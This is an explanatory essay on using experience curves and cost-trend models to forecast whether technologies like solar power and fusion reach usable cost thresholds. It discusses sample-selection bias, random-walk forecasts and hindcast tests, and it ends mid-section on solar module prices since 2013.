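# Using Experience Curves to Tell Technologies That Arrive from Those That Keep Receding

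## What an experience curve is, and what it means for a technology to arrive

An experience curve is a pattern in which the unit cost of a manufactured product falls by roughly the same percentage each time producers double the total number of units they have ever made. Forecasters use the pattern to estimate when, if ever, a new technology will be cheap enough for ordinary buyers.

Research on both solar modules (panels of cells that turn sunlight into electricity) and fusion power (electricity from joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does) goes back to the 1950s. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the price of a solar module at $256 per watt of capacity in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money. By 2013 the price had fallen to $0.82, a drop by a factor of about 2,330. Nobody yet sells electricity from fusion. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*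 (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) reports that researchers' estimates of the time remaining went from about 19 years up to 28 and back down to 18, rather than staying at 30 as the old joke has it. The practical problem is to tell which of the two a new technology resembles before anyone knows the outcome.

### Wright's law

Theodore Paul Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published the pattern in 1936. He plotted the cost of airplanes against their place in the production sequence. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, the points fell along a curve on ordinary axes and close to a straight line on logarithmic ones. Wright had little data. One of his series stopped short of the 150th airplane and another short of the 40th. The idea had already been part of military procurement for at least a decade, according to Thompson's *The Relationship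 between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012).

A straight line on logarithmic axes is a power law. If c is the cost of a unit, Z is cumulative production and c₁ is the cost of the first unit, then

c = c₁ × Z^ω

where the exponent ω (omega) is negative if cost falls. Put 2Z in place of Z and the right-hand side becomes 2^ω × c₁ × Z^ω. A doubling therefore multiplies cost by 2^ω, whatever Z was to begin with, and the percentage fall per doubling, called the experience rate, is 1 − 2^ω.

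For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated ω at −0.380 from 41 years of prices. Since 2^−0.380 is 0.768, each doubling cut the price by about 23%. A cruder check gives nearly the same answer. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* has cumulative capacity going from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 in 2019, almost 21 doublings, while the price went from $106 to $0.38 a watt. That works out at 24% per doubling. (The 19.3% on the same page is an arithmetical slip, but 20% is a common figure for solar, because the average over many older studies comes out there.)

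In the equation, c can mean either the cost of the next unit or the average cost of all the units made so far. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses the average in its *Cumulative Average Formulation*, which it attributes to Wright. In the GAO's example, the first 10 units average $100, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81. Units 11 to 20 must therefore average $80, and units 21 to 40 must average $72. Both series fall by 10% per doubling, so the experience rate is the same under either definition, but anyone who mistakes the running average for the cost of the next unit will overestimate that cost.

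The choice of vertical axis matters more. "Learning curve", the older name, traditionally referred to hours of labour. The Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy, coined "experience curve" in 1966 for the behaviour of overall cost, according to its founder's account in Henderson, *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*. The two can fall by very different amounts, as they did for the B-17 bomber. At Boeing's Seattle plant, by Mishina's figures, direct labour per airframe fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944, and a simple fit gives a 27.9% reduction per doubling of cumulative output. Over the whole programme, the price the government paid fell by only about 40%, from $242,200 to $144,824, though the airplane improved a good deal in the meantime. Materials, which a labour curve leaves out, made up most of the cost.

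Why cost should fall with cumulative production is not fully settled. Of the three explanations Wright offered, Thompson counts only one as unambiguously organisational learning. The other two fit ordinary economies of scale just as well. The Boston Consulting Group nonetheless told its clients in the 1960s that all costs fell by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative production, without limit. Nuclear power is a counterexample. Farmer and Lafond found that the cost of its electricity in the United States had generally risen, by a factor of two or three, since the first commercial plants. Many products follow Wright's law, each at its own rate, but some do not.

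### Cost against time

The other common way to describe falling cost ignores production altogether. Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The generalised Moore's law extends the idea to any technology whose cost falls, or whose performance rises, by a constant percentage each year:

p = p₀ × e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the starting cost, t is time in years, and μ (mu) is the drift, the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost. Lafond and colleagues report a drift of −0.121 for solar modules, which means their cost fell about 11% a year.

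Sahal noticed in 1979 that steady growth in production makes the two laws coincide. Suppose cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, so that Z = Z₀ × e^(rt). Solve that for t, substitute it into the generalised Moore's law, and the result is p = p₀ × (Z/Z₀)^(μ/r). That is Wright's law, with

ω = μ / r

For solar, r was 0.318, so the exponent was −0.121 / 0.318 = −0.38. Lafond and colleagues got the same exponent by regressing yearly changes in price on yearly changes in cumulative production. Cumulative solar production doubled every 2.2 years, and at a drift of −0.121 the price fell 23% in that time.

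The identity holds well for most technologies and poorly for a few. These are five of the 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues fitted, and the experience rates follow from the fitted exponents.

| Technology | Yearly cost drift, μ | Yearly growth of cumulative production, r | μ / r | Fitted ω | Experience rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | −0.86 | −0.849 | 44% |
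| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.318 | −0.38 | −0.380 | 23% |
| Neoprene rubber | −0.021 | 0.015 | −1.40 | −1.447 | 63% |
| Primary aluminium | −0.022 | 0.092 | −0.24 | −0.206 | 13% |
| Wind turbines | −0.038 | 0.357 | −0.11 | −0.071 | 5% |

Neoprene has the highest experience rate in the table but the slowest fall in cost. Its cumulative production grew so slowly that it would take 46 years to double, so a 63% fall in cost per doubling came to only 2% a year. The rate is also uncertain, because Lafond and colleagues had no record of early production and had to infer it, a correction that raises the estimated rate most for slow-growing products. Wind turbines fit the identity badly for a different reason. Their production came in bursts, and the regression gives the most weight to the years when cumulative production jumped, whereas dividing one average by the other treats all years alike.

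Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked the identity on 62 technologies and found that the values clustered tightly around it, because production of nearly all of them had grown roughly exponentially. While production grows steadily, the two laws give nearly the same forecast, so either is useful for forecasting, but past data can hardly show which one captures the cause. Their forecasts differ when the growth rate of production changes. If every solar factory closed tomorrow, the generalised Moore's law would still predict that solar costs fall by 11% a year, while Wright's law would predict that they stop falling.

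The best evidence on whether costs fall because of production experience or a trend independent of it comes from the Second World War, when military need, rather than low prices, drove production. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that both lowered costs, in roughly similar proportions. A government that subsidises production to push costs down should therefore probably expect a smaller reduction than the fitted experience rate implies.

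### Four senses of arrival

Whether a technology has arrived depends on what "arrived" means, which forecasters often don't specify. It usually means that someone has shown the technology works, that someone has sold it, that it is competitive for some buyers, or that it is in wide use.

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) compares 13 successful products. It dates invention to the first laboratory test of a prototype. For solar that is 1954, when Bell Laboratories made a silicon cell, although physicists had known the underlying effect since the 1870s. It dates the market introduction of a power source to the first commercial units supplying the grid, which for solar came in Germany, 37 years after the cell. But Bell's engineers were already powering telephone lines in Georgia with a solar module in 1955, and the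 Vanguard I satellite carried solar cells in 1958. The date solar arrived therefore depends on the use, and it arrived in satellites more than thirty years before it arrived on the German grid.

Competitiveness also depends on the buyer. Satellites can't draw power from a grid, so a solar price that would have been absurd for a rooftop was acceptable in orbit. Large solar plants compete with coal and gas, and they have clearly won on the cost of generation. *91% of New Renewable Projects Now Cheaper Than Fossil Fuels Alternatives* (2025), from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), reports that solar in 2024 was on average 41% cheaper than the cheapest fossil alternative.

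Wide use is the vaguest sense of "arrive". Gross and colleagues use the date when a technology first reaches 20% of its peak number in use, and they list other authors who draw the line anywhere from 1% to 50% of a market. For a product that is still spreading, they use the peak so far, which makes the 20% date too early. Solar plants generated 2,778 of the world's 31,779 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, or 8.7%, according to figures from the think-tank Ember in Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). They also met three quarters of that year's growth in demand. Most people would call that wide use, but it falls short of a quarter of the world's energy supply, a threshold the energy historian Vaclav Smil has used.

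Fusion has at least partly passed the earliest of these tests and none of the others. Researchers at the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, have achieved ignition ten times, its owner's fusion director told Gizmodo in *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026). Ignition means the reaction releases more energy than the lasers deliver to the fuel. This shows that the reaction works but not that a power plant would, since a plant must also make up for the energy that the lasers and other equipment waste. The facility exists mainly to supply data for national security experiments, and there is no fusion power to sell yet.

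A first sale is weak evidence that a technology will spread, because many technologies reach the market and then stall. The International Energy Agency (IEA) grades technologies on a readiness scale, described in its *Innovation Gaps*, on which level 4 is an early prototype and level 9 is commercial availability. Of the 640 entries the agency now tracks, about 115 are on sale but buyers have not taken them up, according to its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026). Around 40% of the designs that were not yet on the market in 2020 have since moved up at least one level, compared with only 20% of those already on sale.

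### Threshold, gap and receding dates

Testing a claim about arrival requires a numerical threshold, the cost or performance at which a technology becomes worth using for a stated purpose. The gap is the ratio of the present value to that threshold. The US Department of Energy once set a target of $0.05 per kilowatt-hour for solar electricity. Farmer and Lafond used $0.177 for 2013, which makes the gap about 3.5. By 2025 the average for new solar plants was $0.044 per kilowatt-hour, according to IRENA figures reported by Balkan Green Energy News (2026), so that gap has closed.

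The unit of price has to match the purpose. Module prices are in dollars per watt of capacity and electricity prices in dollars per kilowatt-hour. Because the rest of a solar plant has not become cheaper as fast as its modules, a gap measured in one unit does not carry over to the other. Thresholds can also move. Solar's was nearly stationary, because coal, its main rival, has been up to about three times dearer in some periods than in others but has become neither cheaper nor more expensive overall in 150 years. A fusion plant will have to compete with whatever electricity costs on the day it opens, and cheap solar has probably made that harder.

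A receding technology is one whose predicted arrival date moves back about as fast as time passes. If a technology is "always 30 years away", its date slips by one year every year. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, a letter drawing on 60 years in the field, recalls that the wait researchers promised always matched the age of their programmes, first one decade, then two, then three. By that account, the date slipped by two years every year. The term describes only predictions, so laboratory results can improve steadily while the date recedes, if people underestimated at the start how much improvement was needed.

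### The missing production

An experience curve is hard to apply to a technology like fusion, because the curve needs production data and a technology that has not arrived has almost none. If no units have been sold, there is nothing to plot, since zero has no logarithm. A handful of prototypes can be plotted, but there is little to learn from them, because going from one unit to four counts as two doublings, the same as going from 100,000 to 400,000, and the design may change with every unit. Even for the B-17, Mishina starts the curve with the version whose basic design Boeing had frozen and leaves out the 134 aircraft built before it.

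A lack of production data can exclude fast-improving technologies from experience-curve studies. Farmer and Lafond included DNA sequencing in their study of cost against time, but Lafond and colleagues had to drop it from their study of experience curves because they could find no production figures.

Cost falls as producers make more, producers make more when buyers appear, and most buyers wait for the cost to fall. According to the IEA, without demand there is "no chance of progressing down the cost curve". Solar power got out of this circle through buyers such as satellite builders, who had a use for a few expensive watts. It is hard to think of a customer for a small, expensive amount of fusion power.

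Before its first sale, a technology usually has a performance curve, a record of some technical measure over time, such as the efficiency of a laboratory cell. Funk and Magee, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found that technologies can improve a good deal before production builds up, so these early records contain information. Because they track improvement over time, the generalised Moore's law applies to them instead of Wright's law. They are useful to a forecaster only to the extent that the laboratory measure tracks the cost buyers will eventually face.

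## Choosing the measure and gathering cases, including the failures

A forty-year cost record is of little use unless its first and last entries refer to the same thing. Electricity comes close to meeting this condition because a kilowatt-hour still runs a one-kilowatt heater for an hour, as it did in 1956. A forecaster can therefore plot coal, nuclear and solar power on the same axis. Farmer and Lafond call electricity a favourable but imperfect case. Making coal and nuclear plants cleaner and safer has cost money, so part of a rise in cost can reflect a better product, and a solar kilowatt-hour is available only when the sun shines.

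Rocket launches have a similarly stable unit, the kilogram sent to space. *From Sputnik to Starship* found that launch cost per kilogram fell by 0.34% for every 1% increase in cumulative payload, an experience rate of about 21%. The paper counts each rocket's payload capacity, so a half-empty rocket adds as much experience as a full one.

Price per set is a poor measure for television because it leaves out improvements in quality and so understates progress. In the series that Farmer and Lafond used, the price of a black-and-white set in 1958 dollars fell by about 7% a year over 22 years, but sets also improved a great deal in that time. If a $400 set is replaced by another $400 set with twice the screen area, the price per set stays the same while the price per square inch halves. The economist Robert Gordon worked out quality corrections for many household durables, but Farmer and Lafond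 judged that correcting their whole collection would take too much work, and that dropping every doubtful series would leave them with little data.

Some of their series measure physical quantities rather than money. Baselight's *Cost Of Different Technologies* (2023), a repost of the data, lists gallons per mile for cars, cows per million pounds of milk, and acres per thousand bushels of corn. These units need no correction for inflation, but acres per bushel leaves out what the farmer spent on seed and fertiliser.

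Another approach is to build a measure that captures quality. Christopher Magee of MIT told MIT News that he began by choosing metrics case by case for technologies that were improving more slowly than computer chips. His group's metric for one kind of 3D printing multiplies speed by build volume, then divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. This is a sensible summary of printer quality, but no buyer has a threshold in those units, so it does little to show whether the technology has arrived.

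The choice of metric may matter less for the rate of improvement than for how far the technology still has to go. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) counts 71 metrics across 28 of the Magee group's technologies, and *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) reports that different metrics for the same technology improve at roughly the same rate. Even so, a technology can be much closer to being good enough on one metric than on another.

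### Cost, price and the whole system

A product's production cost and its price can diverge for years. Suppose a maker's cost falls from $100 to $50 over a decade. It charges $80 at the start, to win customers, and $60 at the end, to earn back its losses. Cost has halved, but price has fallen by only a quarter. Cost figures are often unavailable, so researchers use prices instead, and Lafond and colleagues warn of the bias this can introduce. The solar data, for example, are average selling prices collected by consulting firms. Lieberman (1984), in *The Learning Curve and Pricing in the Chemical Processing Industries*, found that market concentration strongly influenced how flexible prices were.

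Price is the better measure of arrival because buyers compare it with their threshold. But a price below cost will not last, so it helps to check whether the makers are earning a profit.

The cost may also fall for only one part of what the buyer needs. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) examines this problem in electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Factories mass-produce the core of the machine, the stack, but most of a project's capital cost is in the compressors, tanks and other equipment around the stack and in design, permits and construction. These other costs will probably fall more slowly, as they have for solar plants.

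In a hypothetical plant, the stack initially accounts for 35% of the cost and gets 20% cheaper with each doubling, the rate in Atouife and Jenkins's central scenario. Everything else gets 5% cheaper per doubling. After five doublings, the plant costs 38% less. Applying the stack's rate to the whole plant would have predicted a 67% fall. The plant's own experience rate also falls, from 10% at the first doubling to 8% at the fifth, because the parts that get cheaper more slowly make up a growing share of the cost.

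A forecaster also has to decide which production to count. Electrolysers come in two main types, an alkaline one built mostly from cheap materials such as nickel and a membrane one that needs platinum and iridium. If both share one experience curve, the forecast shows membrane machines getting cheaper as alkaline machines are sold, even if nobody builds any membrane machines. With separate curves, it shows membrane machines staying expensive in that case. Atouife and Jenkins think some knowledge passes between the two, but not all of it, and recommend running the forecast under several assumptions.

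### The Performance Curve Database

Most statistical work on experience curves relies on one collection, the Performance Curve Database. Béla Nagy and others built it at the Santa Fe Institute, using cost histories from research articles, government reports, market research and personal communications. For their 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues used every series they could find that kept the same unit and had at least 10 years of both cost and production figures with no gaps. They applied no other filter because they needed a large sample to get statistically significant results.

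Choosing technologies because their data are available is reasonable for testing whether one formula forecasts better than another, but not for learning how technologies usually turn out. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that the database comes from experience curves already in the literature and is not a representative sample. Researchers have more reason to publish a cost history when the cost fell, so a collection of published curves probably overrepresents successes.

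The database also leans heavily towards chemicals. Farmer and Lafond took most of their 66 technologies from it, and they label 43 of the 66 as chemicals, including metals such as aluminium. They trace the chemical data to the Boston Consulting Group's 1972 book *Perspectives on Experience* but don't say how many of the series came from it. Lafond and colleagues say only that the book's chemicals are "a large part" of the data. The number may be well below 43, because Baselight lists 34 of the chemical series in 1966 dollars and nine in 1958 dollars, which suggests two sources. Farmer and Lafond also name Lieberman's study of 37 chemical products among the database's sources.

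The chemical records mostly end around the time the book appeared. The oil crisis of 1973 then raised the price of the raw material for most plastics. Records running to 1985 might well have shown fewer steady declines.

Even the count of 66 is slightly too high. Farmer and Lafond removed series that were too similar, but low-density polyethylene, aluminium and magnesium each seem to appear twice under slightly different names.

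### The 13 that did not clearly improve

Farmer and Lafond wanted to study improving technologies, so they tested whether each of the 66 had a real downward trend in cost. Using the yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, they checked whether chance alone could plausibly have produced the average fall. They dropped the 13 technologies for which they could not rule out chance at the 10% level and used the other 53 in the rest of their analysis. The table lists six of the 13 and, for comparison, two that passed.

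| Series | Years of data | Yearly cost drift, μ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon black | 9 | −0.01 | Kept |
| Primary magnesium | 40 | −0.04 | Kept |
| Magnesium | 19 | 0.00 | Dropped |
| Ethanol (Brazil) | 25 | −0.05 | Dropped |
| Corn (US) | 34 | −0.02 | Dropped |
| Gas pipelines (onshore) | 14 | −0.02 | Dropped |
| Crude oil | 23 | +0.01 | Dropped |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +0.13 | Dropped |

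Whether a technology passes the test depends on how steadily its cost fell as well as how fast. Brazilian ethanol got cheaper about five times as fast as carbon black, but it failed because its cost varied so much that the trend could have been chance. Carbon black passed because its cost fell by 1% a year with very little variation. Magnesium passed on the longer data series and failed on the shorter one, so the result for what looks like the same metal depended on which years were recorded.

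Nuclear electricity is the clearest failure. Its drift of +0.13 means that its cost rose by about 14% a year, which compounds to roughly a twelvefold rise over 20 years of data. Farmer and Lafond themselves, however, describe the increase as two- or threefold. The discrepancy probably arises because an average of yearly changes depends only on the first and last values, so an unusually cheap plant at the start of the series or an unusually expensive one at the end exaggerates the drift. The cost of nuclear power certainly went up, but 14% a year is an unreliable estimate of how fast.

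Dropping these 13 limits what a forecaster can learn from the other 53. Farmer and Lafond applied their test to each full record, including the later years that their hindcasts were meant to predict. A forecaster in 1970, with only a few years of nuclear costs, could not have known to leave nuclear out. The reported accuracy therefore applies to technologies already known to improve, and is probably better than a forecaster should expect for a technology picked at random. Farmer and Lafond also checked whether their choice of technologies mattered by discarding about half of the 53 at random and repeating the analysis 10,000 times. The errors grew with time in much the same way, which suggests that the results don't depend much on which improving technologies are included. The check could not measure the effect of leaving out technologies that hadn't improved, because none were in the samples.

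### The technologies nobody ever made

A forecaster could put the 13 back, but a larger omission is harder to fix. Fusion power has no sales to record, so it isn't in the database, and neither is anything else that engineers promised but nobody ever manufactured. Even the worst performer in the collection, nuclear electricity, is a commercial product that supplies power to millions of people.

The database can't be used to work out what share of promised technologies fail, because nobody has counted the attempts. Fifty-three out of 66 is 80%, but if the 66 were what remained of 330 attempts, the true success rate would be 16%.

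The gap also makes warning signs and good signs look more reliable than they are. Imagine that in 1980 engineers were promising 100 new technologies, and that 20 of them eventually reached the market. Of those 20, 18 had improved steadily in the laboratory beforehand, as had 40 of the 80 that never reached the market. Someone who later collects the histories of products on sale will see only the 20. Steady improvement will look like a guarantee of reaching the market, although only 18 of the 58 technologies that improved steadily did so.

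Of the 58 steady improvers on the full list, 18 (31%) arrived. Steady improvement still helps predict arrival, since only two of the other 42 technologies (5%) arrived. But a forecaster who relied on the collection would be about three times too confident.

The same thing may be happening now with electrolysers. By 2024, developers had announced 520 gigawatts of projects, according to Atouife and Jenkins, but only 20 gigawatts had reached a final investment decision, the point at which a company commits the money. Some of the other 500 may still go ahead, but any that do not will be missing from an experience curve, which includes only machines that were built.

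### Other collections and their rules

The main alternative collection comes from Magee's group. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) contains the group's series, with 398 measurements. The group looked for long runs of data from credible sources and included as many technologies as it could find. Because it measured performance, it didn't need production figures, so it could include technologies such as superconductors (measured by operating temperature) and flywheels for storing energy. Every technology in the collection improved, at rates from 0.012 a year for hybrid corn to 0.651 for optical telecommunications, which nearly doubled in performance every year.

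One reason is that the group fitted its rates only to record-breaking values. A year without a record adds no point to the fit, so a stall at the end of a series doesn't change the rate. The superconductor series stops in 1995, for example, and its rate would have been the same if no better material had appeared in the following 20 years.

Passenger aircraft are a more striking case. In the data from 1926 to 1975, the number of passengers multiplied by speed grew exponentially at a rate of 0.122 a year, with a nearly perfect fit. If that trend had continued for another 50 years, an airliner in 2025 would score about 450 times as high on this measure as one in 1975. The largest airliners now carry several hundred people at about the same speed as in 1975.

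Singh and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of availability. They noted that technologies with reliable measurements cover less than 15% of US patents, and that researchers have rarely measured software or clinical medicine. So they sorted 97% of US patents into 1,757 technologies and estimated a rate for each from how central its patents are in the citation network. This is closer to a complete list, since an inventor can patent something that never sells. However, the rates are predictions from a method fitted to the same 30 measured technologies. Even among those, a prediction can be far off. For electronic computation, the measured rate is 0.33 and the predicted rate is 1.02.

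AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, included stalls in its collection *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023). The collection's 11 series contain 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus. The group went looking for plateaus and identified them by eye, so its count is no better as a base rate than the 53 improvers are. Singh and colleagues would also object that a short stretch of a noisy exponential often looks like a plateau even though the long-run trend continues. That may be true of computer memory, but it is hard to believe of airliners.

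### What a fair comparison needs

To find out how often technologies like fusion arrive, a forecaster has to choose cases by what they looked like at some past date, before the outcome was known. One might take every energy technology that had a working prototype and no sales in 1980. The list should come from documents written in 1980, such as government research programmes or trade journals, because people asked today will mostly remember the winners. The measure and the threshold should come from the same documents, because someone choosing a threshold afterwards can too easily pick one that the technology happened to meet.

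Every case on the list has to stay on it. A technology whose records stop in 1987 should normally count as not having arrived, unless there is evidence that it did, whereas a database built from whatever data are available would leave it out. It also helps to decide in advance how to count a technology that arrives and then disappears. Black-and-white television, for example, got cheaper for two decades before colour sets replaced it, and most people would count it as a success.

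The start and end dates also need to be set in advance. Otherwise the researcher can end the aircraft series in 1975 or the plastics series in 1972, usually without meaning to, because the source ends there.

The end date also raises the question of what to do with cases that are still open. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) compares the problem to studying human lifespans using only people who have already died. Suppose forecasters in 2010 expected each of ten technologies to take 20 years. By 2025, four have arrived, all of them necessarily early. Leaving out the six that are still open makes the forecasters look too pessimistic, even if none of the six ever arrives. The paper found this bias in data from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and describes it as easy to remove. For technologies, the simplest way to remove it is to choose a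 starting year early enough that every forecast made that year has come due.

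## Fitting the curve and stating the odds of reaching a threshold

With a cost record in a stable unit, a forecaster can estimate how likely the cost is to be below a threshold in any future year. The method used here is from Farmer and Lafond, who model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from the new value.

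An older method is to draw the best straight line through the logarithms. The two methods differ most after an unusual year. If a shortage pushes the price 30% above the line, a forecast based on the line begins with an immediate drop back to it. Nagy and colleagues fitted lines, which is why their solar forecast opens with a sharp one-year fall. A random walk forecast starts from the latest price and treats the extra 30% as permanent. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially over short periods.

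### From prices to a drift and a volatility

Suppose a product's inflation-adjusted cost falls from $100 to $61 in five years. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, so the forecaster takes the natural logarithm of each year's cost and calculates the year-to-year changes.

| Year | Cost | Logarithm of cost | Change in logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 4.605 | |
| 1 | $95 | 4.554 | −0.051 |
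| 2 | $80 | 4.382 | −0.172 |
| 3 | $78 | 4.357 | −0.025 |
| 4 | $66 | 4.190 | −0.167 |
| 5 | $61 | 4.111 | −0.079 |

Six costs give m = 5 changes. Their average is the drift, μ = −0.099. Subtracting this average from each change, squaring the results, adding them up, dividing by m − 1 and taking the square root gives the volatility, K = 0.067.

The projected cost is the latest cost multiplied by e^(μτ), where τ is the number of years ahead. In ten years, the $61 product should cost about $23. This is a median, so the true cost is as likely to be above it as below.

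### How far off the projection may be

The variance of the error in the projected logarithm, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first part, K²τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds an independent shock with variance K², so the variances add up.

The τ²/m term accounts for error in the estimated drift. The drift is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m, and the projection multiplies any error in it by τ, the number of years ahead. If the drift is wrong by 0.02, the logarithm is wrong by 0.2 after ten years and by 0.4 after twenty. The τ and τ²/m terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than the record goes back, most of its variance comes from error in the drift.

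K is also an estimate, so with a short record the forecaster should replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which gives more weight to extreme outcomes. The change doubles the expected squared error at m = 5 and adds about 12% at m = 20.

### The odds for a technology that costs four times too much

A hypothetical technology costs four times the threshold, with μ = −0.10, K = 0.15 and m = 20. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so the median cost, whose logarithm falls by 0.10 a year, reaches the threshold in 13.9 years.

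The odds for a particular year depend on how far the median is from the threshold, measured in standard deviations:

- In year 10, the drift has taken 1.0 off the logarithm, and 0.386 remains. The standard deviation is 0.15 × √(10 + 100/20) = 0.581. The cost has to come out at least 0.66 standard deviations below its median, and the chance of that is 25%.
- In year 20, the drift has taken off 2.0, which is 0.614 more than necessary. The standard deviation is 0.15 × √(20 + 400/20) = 0.949, so the median is 0.65 standard deviations past the threshold. The chance that the cost is below the threshold is 74%.

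These are the odds that the cost is below the threshold in that year. The odds that it has fallen below the threshold at some point by then are a bit higher, since a cost can fall below it and rise again.

If the drift is −0.02 instead and everything else stays the same, the median wait becomes 69 years, and the odds of reaching the threshold fall to 2% by year 10 and 15% by year 20. With a drift this small and noisy, there is a 28% chance that the true drift is not downwards, so the odds never rise above 72%.

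Even the 15% is too high for most slow technologies, because it depends on large random shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve slowly also tend to improve steadily, and their fitted line gives a typical volatility of about 0.035 for a drift of −0.02. With that volatility, the chance of reaching the threshold by year 20 is practically zero. But some slow series are as noisy as the invented one. American corn had the same drift and a volatility of 0.17.

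### When bad years come in runs

The formula assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. In real cost records, a bad year is often followed by another bad year, a pattern called positive autocorrelation. Some of this arises because a yearly figure is usually an average over the year, and averaging a random walk makes neighbouring changes correlated. Farmer and Lafond model the autocorrelation by letting a fraction θ (theta) of each year's shock carry over into the next year.

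Runs of bad or good years make the forecast less certain. For long records and distant forecasts, Lafond and colleagues use a simple correction that multiplies the variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²). At θ = 0.63, the value that best matched Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors, the variance is 1.9 times as large and the standard deviation 38% larger. The table gives the odds for the invented technology, using Farmer and Lafond's full formula.

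| Drift | Shocks | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | Independent | 25% | 74% | 89% |
| −0.10 | θ = 0.63 | 31% | 68% | 82% |
| −0.02 | Independent | 2% | 15% | 27% |
| −0.02 | θ = 0.63 | 6% | 22% | 33% |

The correction moves every probability of reaching the threshold by a given date towards 50%, but it does not change the median wait.

### Tests on past data

A hindcast is a forecast that uses only the data available at some past date, which the researcher then compares with what happened. Nagy and colleagues used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. The first three were the generalised Moore's law, Wright's law, and a variant of Wright's law that uses cumulative production a year earlier. Goddard's formula uses annual production, on the theory that costs fall because factories get bigger. The fifth formula combines annual with cumulative production,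 and the sixth, by the economist William Nordhaus, combines time with cumulative production.

Wright's law performed best across the 37,745 forecast errors scored, with Moore's law close behind. Goddard's formula did worse over short periods, and the formula combining annual and cumulative production did worse over long ones. Nordhaus's formula fitted the past well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the comparison. It uses both time and cumulative production, which usually rise together, so a regression can do little to separate their effects. A good fit to past costs is therefore poor evidence that a formula will forecast well, particularly when it has an extra parameter.

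Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

Farmer and Lafond also tested whether the error formula itself is right. For each of their 53 improving technologies, they went to every possible past year, estimated μ and K from the five latest changes up to that year, and forecast every later year in the record. This produced 8,212 hindcasts, and they mainly used the 6,391 that looked 20 years ahead or less. Because these forecasts overlap heavily, they also generated artificial cost records with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities, and ran the same procedure on them to see how large the errors should be.

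The forecast errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but with independent shocks the formula underestimated the squared errors by a factor of about two. Setting θ to 0.63 fixed this at nearly every forecast horizon. However, θ may not measure only autocorrelation, since direct estimates from the cost records average about 0.25, a value the tests rejected. The larger value probably also compensates for things the model leaves out, such as changing drifts. It is still the safer choice for a forecaster who wants realistic odds.

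Forecast errors shrank as the number of past changes used went from 4 to 16, so using the whole record is best. More than about 11 years ahead, actual progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

The evidence at long range is thin despite the 6,391 hindcasts. The number of hindcasts a record yields grows roughly with the square of its length, so the 79-year record for American milk, almost twice as long as any other, supplies about a fifth of the total. Only nine of the 53 technologies have enough data for a 20-year hindcast, and milk accounts for 54 of the 121 such hindcasts. Farmer and Lafond found that weighting every technology equally left the overall pattern much the same, but the 20-year odds are still based on nine products, all of which improved.

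### Why Wright's and Moore's laws nearly tie

The same method works for an experience curve, with the exponent ω in place of the drift. To forecast, Lafond and colleagues raise the projected growth factor of cumulative production to the power ω and multiply the latest cost by the result.

A test on 51 technologies gave Wright's law a large advantage, because each hindcast used the production that actually followed. Wright's law still beat Moore's law only slightly, and the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

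Cumulative production is hard to distinguish from a time trend because it grows so smoothly. If output has grown by 10% a year for a long time, the total ever made is about ten times the latest year's output. A normal year adds 10% to that total, and a year with output 30% below normal still adds 7%. In the black-and-white television data, the standard deviation of yearly growth was 0.365 for production and 0.093 for cumulative production.

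The error formulas show the same thing. For Wright's law, the τ²/m term in the variance becomes the square of total future growth in log cumulative production, divided by the sum of the squared past yearly growth rates. If growth is the same every year, past and future, that fraction equals τ²/m. Wright's law would do better if past production had been erratic, since large swings make ω easier to estimate, but few technologies have had such swings.

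For most technologies, then, Moore's law is simpler and almost as accurate, unless production is about to speed up or slow down.

### Solar modules since 2013

Farmer and Lafond published a forecast for solar modules that can now be checked. They started from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and used a drift of −0.10, a volatility of 0.15, 33 yearly changes and θ = 0.63. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

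The forecasts in the table follow from Farmer and Lafond's formula and parameters, while the outcomes come from other sources. Our World in Data gives a 2019 price of $0.38 a watt, or about $0.35 in 2013 dollars. ITRPV (2026), the solar industry's annual technology roadmap, gives $0.09 a watt for the end of 2025, or about $0.065 in 2013 dollars, since US consumer prices rose by nearly 40% after 2013.

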